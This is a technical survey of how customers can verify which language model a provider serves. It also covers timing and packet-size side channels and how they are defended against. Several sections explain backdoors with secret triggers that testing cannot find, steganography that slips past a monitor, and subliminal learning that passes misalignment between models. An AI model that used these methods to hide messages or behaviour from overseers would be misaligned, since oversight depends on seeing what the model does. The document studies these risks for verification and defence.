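Resellers without an official agreement appear to substitute models often. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 resembled a small open-weight model, GLM-4-9B. On endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, the fingerprint test wrongly flagged 3% of cases where the model was genuine and missed 5% of substitutions, while Model Equality Testing missed about 19% of substitutions.

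### What a passed test shows

Such a test assumes that the two models are equal and rejects that assumption only if the evidence is strong enough, so a provider passes when the evidence is weak. A pass may mean that the models are equivalent, or that the sample was too small or the kernel unsuitable to detect a difference. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading a pass as proof of faithful service, and note that a provider can change models the next day.

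A pass is stronger evidence that an endpoint serves the published weights when the test has more power. Suppose one endpoint in three differs from those weights, roughly the share Gao and colleagues found, and the test wrongly fails 5% of the endpoints that match. If the test's power is 77%, an endpoint that passes still has about an 11% chance of being different. If the power is 20%, the chance is about 30%, only slightly below the 33% before the test.

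To support a claim of equivalence, the customer has to state how much deviation is acceptable and show that the actual deviation is smaller. This is easiest if each test reveals for certain whether a response deviates. Suppose deviations occur with frequency p. Then n independent tests all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n tests without a deviation, the customer can be 95% confident that the frequency of deviations is at most about 3/n, or 1% after 300 tests. The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and only if the provider treats tests like any other request.

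Random testing does not help against a response triggered by a secret input. Suppose a model behaves normally unless the prompt is one particular string of eight letters. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, such strings, so a million random tests have about a 5 in a million chance of including the right one. If none of them triggers the response, the 3/n bound on its probability is 3 in a million. That bound holds for random prompts, but it gives no protection against someone who knows the string. A 95% chance of finding the string takes about 630 billion random tests.

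### Locked automata and conformance tests

In 1956, Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine by pressing its buttons and watching its outputs. He proved that no finite experiment can distinguish a machine from all others, because some other machine would produce the same outputs during the experiment and different ones later. His examples include machines that, like combination locks, behave unusually only after one exact sequence of inputs.

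Testing can prove equivalence if the tester assumes a limit on the number of states. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 described such a method for deterministic machines that the tester can restart. Suppose the specification has n states and the tester assumes that the implementation has at most m. Each test has three parts:

1. It brings the machine to a state of the specification and takes one step from there.
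2. It continues with an arbitrary sequence of up to m − n inputs.
3. It ends with inputs chosen to reveal which state the machine is in.

If the implementation passes all such tests and the assumption is correct, the two machines are equivalent and, being deterministic, also bisimilar.

The middle part makes the method slow, because each extra state the tester allows for multiplies the number of sequences by the number of possible inputs. Suppose the specification has a single state and answers "no" to every letter. A lock that opens after eight particular letters needs eight states, one for each stage of progress. A tester who allows for eight states will find the lock, but has to try all 209 billion strings of eight letters. If the tester allows for only seven states, the lock will pass all eight billion tests, since each is only seven letters long.

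No useful limit is available for a language model. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10⁵¹⁰⁸ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A planted response could depend on any of them.

An attacker can also deliberately make the trigger hard to find. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the supplier of a classifier can plant behaviour in it so that nobody with only query access can feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original.

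### Removing a planted behaviour without finding it

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa, showed in 2024 that a user can sometimes avoid planted behaviour without knowing where it is. To find the answer for a suspicious input, their methods query the model only at other, randomly chosen inputs and work out the answer from those.

A simple case shows the idea. Suppose a model should compute a linear function f on the numbers from 0 to N − 1, where counting starts again at 0 after N − 1. An attacker has made it give wrong answers on 1% of inputs. To find f(x), the user picks a random number r, asks for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts:

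f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

The values x + r and r are each uniformly random, whatever x is. Each has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, even if x is the attacker's trigger. If the user repeats this three times and takes the majority answer, the error falls to about 0.1%.

This works because the user knows that the correct answers follow a linear rule. The 2024 results cover tasks whose correct answers are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain other functions with a simple structure. Correct responses to open-ended prompts have no known structure of this kind, so the method does not apply to a general-purpose language model.

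### Recomputing the output

Another approach is to check the responses that the customer receives. The software computes each seemingly random choice of token from a starting number called the seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt, settings and seed should get the same text. Like Roscoe's determinism condition, this leaves the provider no free choices in which to hide a deviation.

The same computation often gives slightly different results in practice because computers round after each addition, which makes the order of additions matter. If a machine keeps four digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. In a language model, the order depends on how many requests the server processes together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this varying load as the main reason nearly all providers' outputs vary (quoted in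 Willison, 2025). In one experiment with a large Qwen model, 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different responses. Strictly speaking, the dependence on load also violates noninterference, because one customer's output depends on other customers' requests.

Engineers can remove this variation by always adding in the same order, whatever the load. Thinking Machines Lab published software that does so, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, built it in. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that 10,000 runs on two separate machines with the same type of graphics processor (GPU) all matched exactly. Between two types of GPU, the model's internal scores still differed by about one part in ten million, so EigenAI's verifiers have to use the same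 type as the provider.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a check that tolerates small differences in arithmetic. The model gives every token a score, the software adds random noise computed from the seed, and the token with the highest total wins. The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It feeds the prompt and the provider's response into a trusted copy of the model, which gives the scores for all positions in a single pass.
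2. It adds the noise from the shared seed and determines which token should have won at each position.
3. If the provider's token is the same, the deviation is zero. Otherwise, the deviation is the gap between the two totals.
4. It averages the deviations over many tokens and compares the result with that of honest runs.

Rounding can explain the swap if the expected token has a total of 5.30 and the provider's token has 5.28, but it is a very unlikely explanation if the provider's token has 3.10.

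Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The check separated a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Compressing only the model's working memory to 8 bits was harder to detect and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A compressed model often matches the original on more than 95% of tokens, and those tokens provide no evidence of compression.

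Statistical tests that don't use a shared seed are easier to fool. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its text was, on average, exactly as probable as the original's. A test based on average probability then did little better than chance, while the seed-based check still worked.

The shared seed also limits hidden messages. Suppose a provider can choose freely among three tokens at 2% of positions without raising suspicion. It could then hide 0.02 × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.03 bits per token, or about 32 bits in a 1,000-token response. A provider that can sample tokens without disclosing the seed can hide far more.

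The verifier still has to decide which differences to accept as honest. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, running the same weights in a different program changed the output about as much as compressing the working memory to 8 bits, so Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their honest baseline. This left one program running on two types of GPU. Their standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 against that baseline, but it could when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

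Customers can recompute a random sample of responses rather than all of them. If they check 1% and the provider has substituted 1,000 responses, the chance of missing every substitution is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. But if the provider alters only one response, the chance of missing it is 99%. A response triggered by a secret string is caught only if someone checks that particular response. Even that check fails if the trigger is part of the published weights, because the trusted copy will reproduce the response.

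### Access to the weights

Recomputing a response requires the model's weights, the seed and the exact procedure for drawing tokens. Customers can recompute responses from an open-weight model if the provider shares the seed and the procedure. They need no seed at temperature zero, but a dishonest provider could serve the genuine model for those requests and a different model for all others. For a closed model, only the developer, or someone the developer trusts with the weights, can recompute responses.

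Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version in which the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal values along with the text. This version needs no shared seed and detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. But the record shows only that the advertised model processed the text, not that the model generated it. A provider could produce any text it likes and then run it through the advertised model, although this would use up most of the savings from a cheaper model.

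Cryptographic proofs can show that a provider ran a computation correctly without revealing the model's weights, but they are still far too slow. At the speeds Karvonen and colleagues cite for a model with 13 billion parameters, proving a 2,000-token response would take about 18 days.

Cai and colleagues recommend trusted hardware instead. Some recent processors can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement identifying the program and weights they loaded. In their test on a small Llama model, the hardware protection reduced throughput by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and about 15% with a single request. The provider has to install such hardware and publish enough of its software for outsiders to check the signed statement, and the customer has to trust the manufacturer.

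## Faster text generation with unchanged output

Every test in the previous section compares texts or their probabilities. A provider can honestly pass such tests and still change how a model produces its text. Speculative decoding, which *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes as widely adopted, speeds up a language model without changing the probability of any response. But it makes the speed of a response depend on its content, and an eavesdropper can measure that speed.

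A language model normally needs one full pass through its network to generate each token. A single pass can also check several proposed tokens, and this takes little longer than generating one. In speculative decoding, a small draft model therefore proposes a few tokens, and the large target model checks them together.

### The acceptance rule

Let p(x) be the probability that the target model gives to token x at some position, and q(x) the probability that the draft model gives to it. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out one round of the procedure:

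1. The draft model writes up to K tokens.
2. The target model scores all of them in one pass.
3. The software goes through them in order and accepts each token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and all later ones. It draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).
5. If it accepts every token, it draws one more from the target model's own distribution.

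The rule removes some of the tokens that the draft model proposes too often, and the replacements make up for those it proposes too rarely. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) gives a short proof that the two corrections cancel exactly. A token x can reach the output in two ways:

- The draft model proposes x and the software accepts it. This has probability q(x)·min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).
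- The software rejects the proposal and draws x as the replacement. Let β be the total probability of acceptance, which is the sum of min(p, q) over all tokens. Since max(0, p − q) equals p − min(p, q), these terms add up to 1 − β, and dividing by 1 − β turns them into probabilities. A rejection also has probability 1 − β, so the two factors cancel and leave p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)).

The sum of the two is p(x). The same argument applies at each position, given the tokens before it, so the whole text has the target model's distribution. The proof does not depend on the quality of the draft model, so a bad one makes the system slower but does not change the distribution.

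### The same text at different speeds

Suppose the only possible tokens are "yes" and "no". The target model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the draft model gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2.

| | yes | no |
|---|---|---|
| Draft model proposes it | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of acceptance | 0.625 | 1 |
| Proposed and accepted | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Drawn as a replacement | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total in the output | 0.5 | 0.5 |

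The output distribution is exactly (0.5, 0.5), and the software accepts 70% of the drafts. *Multi-Candidate Speculative Decoding* (2024) gives the acceptance rate as the sum of min(p, q), which is one minus the total variation distance between the two models' distributions. If the draft model also gives 0.5 to each token, the software accepts every draft and the output distribution stays the same.

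Generation speed depends on how often the draft model agrees with the large model. If the draft model writes four tokens per round and each has a 70% chance of acceptance, an average round yields (1 − 0.7⁵)/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 2.8 tokens. If the models always agree, every round yields five. A 500-token response then takes about 180 rounds in the first case and 100 in the second. Small models tend to agree with large ones on easy text, so the speed carries information about what the model is writing.

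### What arrival times reveal

Most chat services stream their responses, sending each piece as soon as it is ready. Anyone watching the connection, such as an internet provider or the operator of a public wireless network, can see the size and arrival time of each encrypted packet.

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) distinguish techniques that speed up all text equally, such as quantization, from those that use less computation on easier text. Only the second kind makes timing depend on content. OpenAI appears to have introduced such techniques gradually. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 handled easy and hard requests at the same speed, but the April 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on easy ones, such as counting to 100.

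For five open-source techniques, arrival times alone were enough to distinguish simulated conversations about medicine from those about programming with 89.5% to 99.8% accuracy after several exchanges. On the ChatGPT website, Carlini and Nasr used both timing and packet sizes to identify which of the two topics a user had asked about. From a single response, they were right in 79% of cases for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. About half the time, they could also identify which of ten languages a response was in.

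These tasks have only a few possible answers, which makes them much easier than finding out what an arbitrary user is discussing. The patterns can also go out of date. Over a month, Carlini and Nasr's accuracy at telling two known prompts apart stayed high on Claude 3 but suddenly fell to chance on GPT-3.5, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

### What packet sizes reveal

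The usual encryption of web traffic adds a fixed number of bytes to a message, so an eavesdropper can work out the original length. With speculative decoding, a round in which the target model accepts more draft tokens often produces a larger packet. Abadi and Gordon's spi calculus does not model the length of encrypted messages, so a secrecy proof in it would not cover this leak.

In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested whether an eavesdropper could identify a user's question from the sequence of packet sizes. The eavesdropper knew the 50 possible medical questions in advance, so random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The table gives the eavesdropper's accuracy for four ways of producing drafts, at a low and a high temperature.

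| Scheme | Where the drafts come from | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of earlier conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences the model generates as it runs | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The large model's internal values | 77.6% | 24% |

Accuracy was much lower when the eavesdropper had prepared with different wordings of the questions, reaching at most 40% for REST and 20% for BiLD and LADE, the other two schemes in that test. An eavesdropper who prepared only with a list of 50 common diseases could still name a disease with similar symptoms in 23% to 36% of cases, compared with 6% for guessing.

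The EAGLE results come from a server more than 1,500 miles from the user. Arrival times alone gave only 14.4% accuracy there, and 6.4% under a simulated heavy load, because network delays and other users' requests disturb the timing but not the packet sizes.

### One topic among thousands of conversations

In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to detect a single topic among unrelated conversations. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted responses.

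They measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% on their data. The score was above 97% for 17 of the 28 models and lowest for Amazon's Nova Lite, at 71.2%. Sizes mattered more than timing for many models. For Mistral Large, the score was 100% with sizes alone and at most 64% with timing alone.

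Real traffic contains far fewer conversations on any one topic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target conversation per 10,000 others. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

Their data cannot establish such a low false-alarm rate. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.026%, or 2.6 per 10,000 conversations, by the 3/n rule from the previous section. At that rate, an eavesdropper who finds 20% of the target conversations would be right about only 7% of those flagged. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about this projection. But 7% is about 700 times the target conversations' share of the traffic, which could be enough for a government deciding whom to investigate.

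In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) extended this work to groups of cooperating AI agents. They studied 60,000 conversations with ten models and 2,838 runs of multi-agent systems, and conclude that encrypted traffic can reveal which model is responding, what kind of prompt the user sent and what task a group of agents is carrying out.

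Turning off speculative decoding would not remove every leak of this kind. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes a leak through the total number of tokens in a response, which affects the response time of any model that generates one token at a time. In a translation service, for example, the number of tokens can indicate the target language.

### Shared prompt caches

A server can also save computation by reusing work between requests. When a model reads a prompt, it computes internal values for each token. A prompt cache stores these values, so the server can skip that work if a later prompt begins with the same text. In chat models, the values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so reusing them leaves the answer unchanged, apart from rounding.

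However, the first token of the answer arrives sooner. If all customers share one cache, a customer can tell from a fast response that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Like outputs that vary with server load, this violates noninterference between customers.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of 17 providers in September and October 2024. The researchers timed responses to prompts whose beginning the provider had just received, and compared the times with those for entirely new prompts. Each prompt was made of 5,000 random letters, so no other customer could have sent it. The researchers reported caching only if the difference in times had less than a 1 in 100 million chance of arising without it.

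They detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, only users in the same organisation shared a cache, as both companies' documentation stated.

Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the affected model, which turns text into lists of numbers for search, before the results were published.

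A negative result in this audit does not prove that a provider has no cache. DeepSeek reports in its responses how many tokens came from its cache, yet the audit found no difference in its response times.

An attacker can use the leak to confirm a guess about the beginning of a long prompt, but for short prompts detection was no better than chance. Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct unknown prompts. One obstacle is that each test puts the guessed prompt into the cache, so a second test may detect only the copy cached by the first. They note that reconstruction may be easier for standard forms in which only a few private details vary.

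### Equivalence relative to a set of observers

Speculative decoding and prompt caching both preserve an equivalence for observers who see only text, and both can break it for observers who also see timing. Alpay and Sarıoğlu (2026), in *Observer-Quotient Security*, a preprint from July 2026, define a distance that makes the set of observers explicit. Let Π be a set of observers, and let π(s) be the distribution of what observer π sees when the system is in state s. The distance between two states is

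d_Π(s, t) = sup over π in Π of TV(π(s), π(t)),

where TV is the total variation distance and "sup" means the largest value, or the limit if no single observer attains it. Two states are equivalent if their distance is zero.

Adding an observer to Π can increase distances but never reduce them, so it can split a class of equivalent states but never merge two classes. Alpay and Sarıoğlu point out that a proof for a small set of observers may fail when a single side channel is added.

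The two-token example shows such a split. In state s the draft model agrees with the target model, and in state t it gives 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose it drafts one token per round and the server sends each round's result in one packet. The distance is 0 for an observer who reads only the text, but an observer who can count the tokens in a packet sees two after an acceptance and one after a rejection. The first packet contains two tokens with probability 1 in state s and 0.7 in state t, so the distance for this observer is 0.3. If the system stays in the same state for ten rounds, the distance is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. The timed bisimilarities that researchers apply to shared databases similarly separate states by comparing rates as well as actions.

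An analyst also has to include observers who combine several observations, because the definition considers each observer in Π separately. Suppose a system outputs "yes" or "no" with equal probability, after either a short or a long delay. In one state, "yes" always comes after the short delay and "no" after the long one, and in the other state the pairing is reversed. An observer who sees only the word or only the delay can't tell the states apart, but an observer who sees both always can.

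Using only packet arrival times, Carlini and Nasr could distinguish two prompts to Claude 3 Opus with just 60% accuracy, because the server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Adding packet sizes, which showed how many tokens each packet contained, raised the accuracy to 100%.

A user who sees both the text and how it is grouped into packets can also learn the provider's secrets. In REST, tokens that arrive together after an accepted draft must occur in the store of earlier conversations. Wei and colleagues recovered about 200,000 different word sequences from such a store in three hours. They recommend using only public data for drafts, with personal details removed.

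Alpay and Sarıoğlu call a step a hidden continuation if it changes the system's state to an equivalent one. Storing a prompt in a shared cache is a hidden continuation for customers who see only text, but not for customers who also measure how quickly the next answer begins.

### Padding, batching and fixed timing

Providers began to hide packet sizes after researchers at Ben-Gurion University showed that token lengths can reveal parts of a response. Cloudflare's remedy, described in *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* (2024), adds a random number of meaningless characters to each message. After McDonald and Bar Or's warning in 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft adopted similar padding, and Mistral and xAI deployed fixes. Other providers declined to act or did not reply.

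The table shows how well several defences worked. The REST results are Wei and colleagues' accuracy in identifying one of 50 questions, and the GPT-4o mini results are McDonald and Bar Or's scores for detecting the money-laundering topic. McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini because it was hard to protect. For most of the other models they tested, batches of five tokens removed most of the risk.

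| Defence | Tested on | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad every packet to 1,024 bytes of text | REST | 100% | 2% | 230 times as much text data |
| Add up to 48 random bytes | REST | 100% | 27% | 5 to 8 times as much text data |
| Combine 20 rounds in one packet | REST | 100% | 52% | Text arrives in delayed blocks |
| Add random text | GPT-4o mini | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data |
| Combine five tokens in one packet | GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in delayed blocks |
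| Insert fake packets | GPT-4o mini | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |

Padding to a constant size is the only defence in the table that reduced the eavesdropper to guessing. It multiplies the size of the text itself by 230, but Carlini and Nasr found that Claude 3 also sent about 150 bytes of formatting with each token. With that formatting included, the total grows less than eightfold. A response that takes 200 rounds then needs about 0.2 megabytes, which is little for a home connection but noticeable for a provider with millions of users.

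Random padding adds less data, but an eavesdropper can learn more from the total size. Suppose each of 200 packets gets between 0 and 48 extra bytes. The padding adds 4,800 bytes on average, with a standard deviation of only about 200 bytes, so an eavesdropper can usually tell apart two responses whose texts differ by 1,000 bytes.

Neither kind of padding hides when packets arrive. A server can hide this too by sending packets of equal size at fixed intervals. If a round takes 50 milliseconds and yields at least one token, the server can always send one token every 50 milliseconds. The user then gets 20 tokens per second, compared with the 55 or so that speculative decoding could deliver in the earlier example. The provider still benefits, because its hardware finishes early and can serve someone else. McDonald and Bar Or prefer fake packets because these do not slow the response down.

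Even a perfectly regular stream reveals the response's length. The server can limit this by sending empty packets after the response ends until the stream's length reaches a multiple of, say, 500 tokens. Responses of up to 2,000 tokens then have only four possible lengths, which reveal at most two bits of information.

Gu and colleagues recommend a separate prompt cache for each user, which removes the leak between users. A provider can instead delay answers that use the cache so that they take as long as the others. Users then lose the gain in speed, but the provider still saves computation.

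Separate caches waste work when many users' prompts begin with the same long public instructions. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) proposes sharing the cache for the common beginning and using separate caches from the point where prompts differ. Addagada estimates that this keeps 93% of the benefit of sharing, but tested the defence only in a simulation based on measurements from a real server. The defence also requires the server to know where the public text ends.

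*Mirage* (2026) keeps the whole cache shared and changes only the timing that customers see. Its gateway disguises the timing of a sensitive prompt only after the first few requests, which still get fast answers. This preserves most of the speed, but an attacker who needs only one measurement to confirm a guess may have it by then.

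## Data passed between models of the same origin

Timing reveals secrets when a comparison covers only text. A secret can also pass through the text itself, even when the text has exactly the right distribution, if the receiver knows something that other observers do not.

Two components, Toss and Mask, each output one bit. Toss outputs the result of a fair coin toss. Mask holds a secret bit s and outputs s ⊕ k, where k is the result of another fair coin toss that one receiver also knows. The operation ⊕ (exclusive or) gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

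| Secret s | Key k | Mask's output s ⊕ k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The key k is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so the output is too. Mask is therefore equivalent to Toss for anyone who doesn't know k, and Mask with secret 0 is equivalent to Mask with secret 1. No statistical test of the output can tell them apart, however many samples it uses. But the receiver, who knows k, computes (s ⊕ k) ⊕ k = s and learns the secret every time.

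The reason is that the probability of an output o is an average over all secrets and keys:

P(o) = Σ P(s)·P(k)·P(o | s, k), summed over s and k.

Very different rules can have the same average. P(o | s, k) is always ½ for Toss, but 0 or 1 for Mask. Averaging over k alone gives P(o | s), which is also ½ for both, so varying the secret does not expose Mask either.

To cover the receiver, an analyst has to compare the joint distribution of the key and the output. Toss produces each of the four pairs (k, o) with probability ¼. Mask produces only (0, 0) and (1, 1) if the secret is 0, and only (0, 1) and (1, 0) if it is 1. The total variation distance between Mask's distributions for the two secrets is 0 for an outsider and 1 for the receiver. The output leaks zero bits to the outsider and one bit to the receiver.

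Mask needs a new key for every bit. If it uses k for both s₁ and s₂, anyone can XOR the two outputs to get s₁ ⊕ s₂, which shows whether the secret bits are equal. A designer can make Mask easier to detect by requiring each component to draw its coin from a disclosed seed, as in the checks that recompute a language model's output.

### Parts that share randomness

Suppose components A and B both output the result of the same fair coin toss. Each output by itself is distributed like a fair coin toss, so an engineer might replace A with a device that tosses its own fair coin. A and B would then agree only half the time instead of always, and the total variation distance between the old and new joint distributions of their outputs is ½.

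This does not contradict the theorems that allow engineers to exchange bisimilar parts, which apply only to parts that influence each other solely through the actions in the model and make their random choices independently. A correct model of this system includes the shared coin as a third component, which A and B both read. In that model, A copies the shared coin's result, so it is not equivalent to a device that tosses its own coin.

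Replacing parts one at a time can also create a leak. Start with two independent fair coins, and let r be a random bit.

1. Replace one coin with a component that outputs s ⊕ r. It is a fair coin by itself, and nobody can read s yet.
2. Replace the other coin with a component that outputs r. This is also a fair coin by itself.

Anyone who sees both outputs can now combine them to get s, although an inspector who tests each replacement separately will approve both.

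Checking every pair of components is not enough either. Suppose three components output r₁, r₂ and s ⊕ r₁ ⊕ r₂, where s is a secret bit and r₁ and r₂ are independent random bits. Any two outputs are then independent random bits, but all three together reveal s. Chaum's dining cryptographers protocol relies on the same effect, since each announcement alone is a random bit and only the parity of all of them is informative. A full check has to cover every combination of outputs, about a million for 20 components with one bit each.

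### Undetectable messages

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message so that nobody notices it exists. In the usual illustration, from Gustavus Simmons, two prisoners plan an escape in letters that the warden reads. The prisoners fail as soon as the warden suspects a hidden message, even if the warden cannot read it.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gives a definition of success. Let C be an innocent message and S one with hidden content. The warden knows how the system works but not the prisoners' secret key. The system is ε-secure if

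D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x)·log₂(P_C(x)/P_S(x)) ≤ ε,

and perfectly secure if this quantity, the relative entropy, is zero. It is zero exactly when the two distributions are equal.

If the warden never accuses an innocent prisoner, a hidden message escapes detection with a probability of at least 2^(−ε). For ε = 0.01, that is 99.3%. This guaranteed probability falls with each additional independent letter unless security is perfect (ε = 0). Over 1,000 letters with ε = 0.01 each, the relative entropy adds up to 10 bits, and the guaranteed probability is about 0.1%.

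In steganography, equal distributions protect the people smuggling information out, whereas in noninterference they protect the owner of the secret. Mask is perfectly secure because its outputs have the same distribution as innocent random bits. Cachin warns against reading too much into this case, since no warden would let prisoners exchange random-looking bits. Security in practice depends on whether the model of innocent messages is accurate.

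Security also depends on what else the warden knows. Suppose innocent letters mention rain only on rainy days. Letters that mention it equally often on random days have the right distribution overall, but a warden who can see the weather will notice the difference. Cachin therefore also defines security relative to outside information that everyone knows, such as the weather.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) write in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that generative models can meet Cachin's condition or come close to it.

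### A preference passed on through numbers

Information can also pass between models without anyone designing a code. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through training data unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. The traits were misalignment, meaning a tendency towards harmful behaviour, and preferences for particular animals. The data were number sequences, computer code and written-out reasoning.

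The experiment with numbers works as follows:

1. A model receives an instruction that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues short lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining answers.
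5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

A control student trains in the same way on numbers from a model that never received the instruction. If only the teacher's student comes to prefer owls, the preference cannot come from training on numbers in general.

OpenAI no longer offers the training service that Cloud and colleagues used for their main experiments. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) replicated the work on models with public weights in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They generated 30,000 answers per teacher, kept 10,000 after filtering and repeated the training with five random seeds. They confirmed the effect for animals on Qwen2.5-7B and also found it for actors and politicians. In one case, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student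 trained on the teacher's answers named him in about 78%.

They also looked for signs of the preference in the numbers themselves. The teacher with the panda preference produced certain numbers, such as 123 and 678, especially often, but so did the control model. A simple classifier trained to tell the two models' sequences apart achieved an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

This failure to find a difference is much weaker than the equivalence of Toss and Mask, whose outputs have provably identical distributions. The teacher's numbers probably have a different distribution from the control's, because students trained on identical distributions would acquire the same preferences on average. As more direct evidence, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) cites earlier work that located the signal in "divergent tokens", the positions where teacher and student predict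 different tokens. Leaving these positions out of the training eliminated the effect.

An inspector who had the teacher's weights and guessed its instruction correctly could therefore succeed by computing how probable each sequence is with and without that instruction. If an average sequence provided 0.001 nats of evidence, 10,000 sequences would provide 10 nats, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. No such calculation helps against Mask if the observer doesn't know the key.

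### Why a common origin matters

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains that subliminal learning occurs only if the teacher and student start from the same weights. Training a model of different origin on the same numbers does not have the same effect.

A model with two weights, a and b, illustrates the reason. Suppose the numbers it writes depend on a + b and its preference for owls depends on b. The teacher is a copy in which b is 0.1 higher, so a + b is also 0.1 higher. A student with the original weights is then trained to match the teacher's numbers. Both weights affect the numbers equally, so training raises each by 0.05. The student's preference for owls therefore rises by half as much as the teacher's, even though the training data contains nothing about owls.

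In a model of different origin, the numbers might depend on a − b instead. Training that produces the same change in the numbers then raises a by 0.05 and lowers b by 0.05, which weakens the student's preference for owls.

The same reasoning works for larger models if the changes are small. Let f(x) be the model's output for input x, let g(x) list how strongly each weight affects that output, and let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the original ones. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about g(x)·Δ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction

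v = Σ (g(x)·Δ)·g(x), summed over the training inputs.

Multiplying this direction by Δ gives v·Δ = Σ (g(x)·Δ)², which is never negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's weights, whatever the training inputs are about. A student with different initial weights has different values of g(x), so the terms in the sum are no longer squares and can be negative.

This calculation covers one small step by a student that sees the teacher's exact outputs. In the replication, the teacher differed from the student by an instruction rather than by its weights, and the student saw only sampled numbers, so the calculation makes the effect plausible there but does not prove it must occur.

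*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* proposes that the teacher acts much like a random network when it generates the data. The teacher's preference causes a meaningless shift in the probabilities of the numbers, but a student with the same internal structure can recover the preference from that shift. This would explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the teacher's text destroys the signal.

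However, paraphrasing does not always help. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal write the paraphrases. Training on them raised the student's preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. The two findings are compatible if the signal lies in word choice, because another model's paraphrase replaces the teacher's word choices, while the teacher's own paraphrase adds new ones.

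### When the effect disappears

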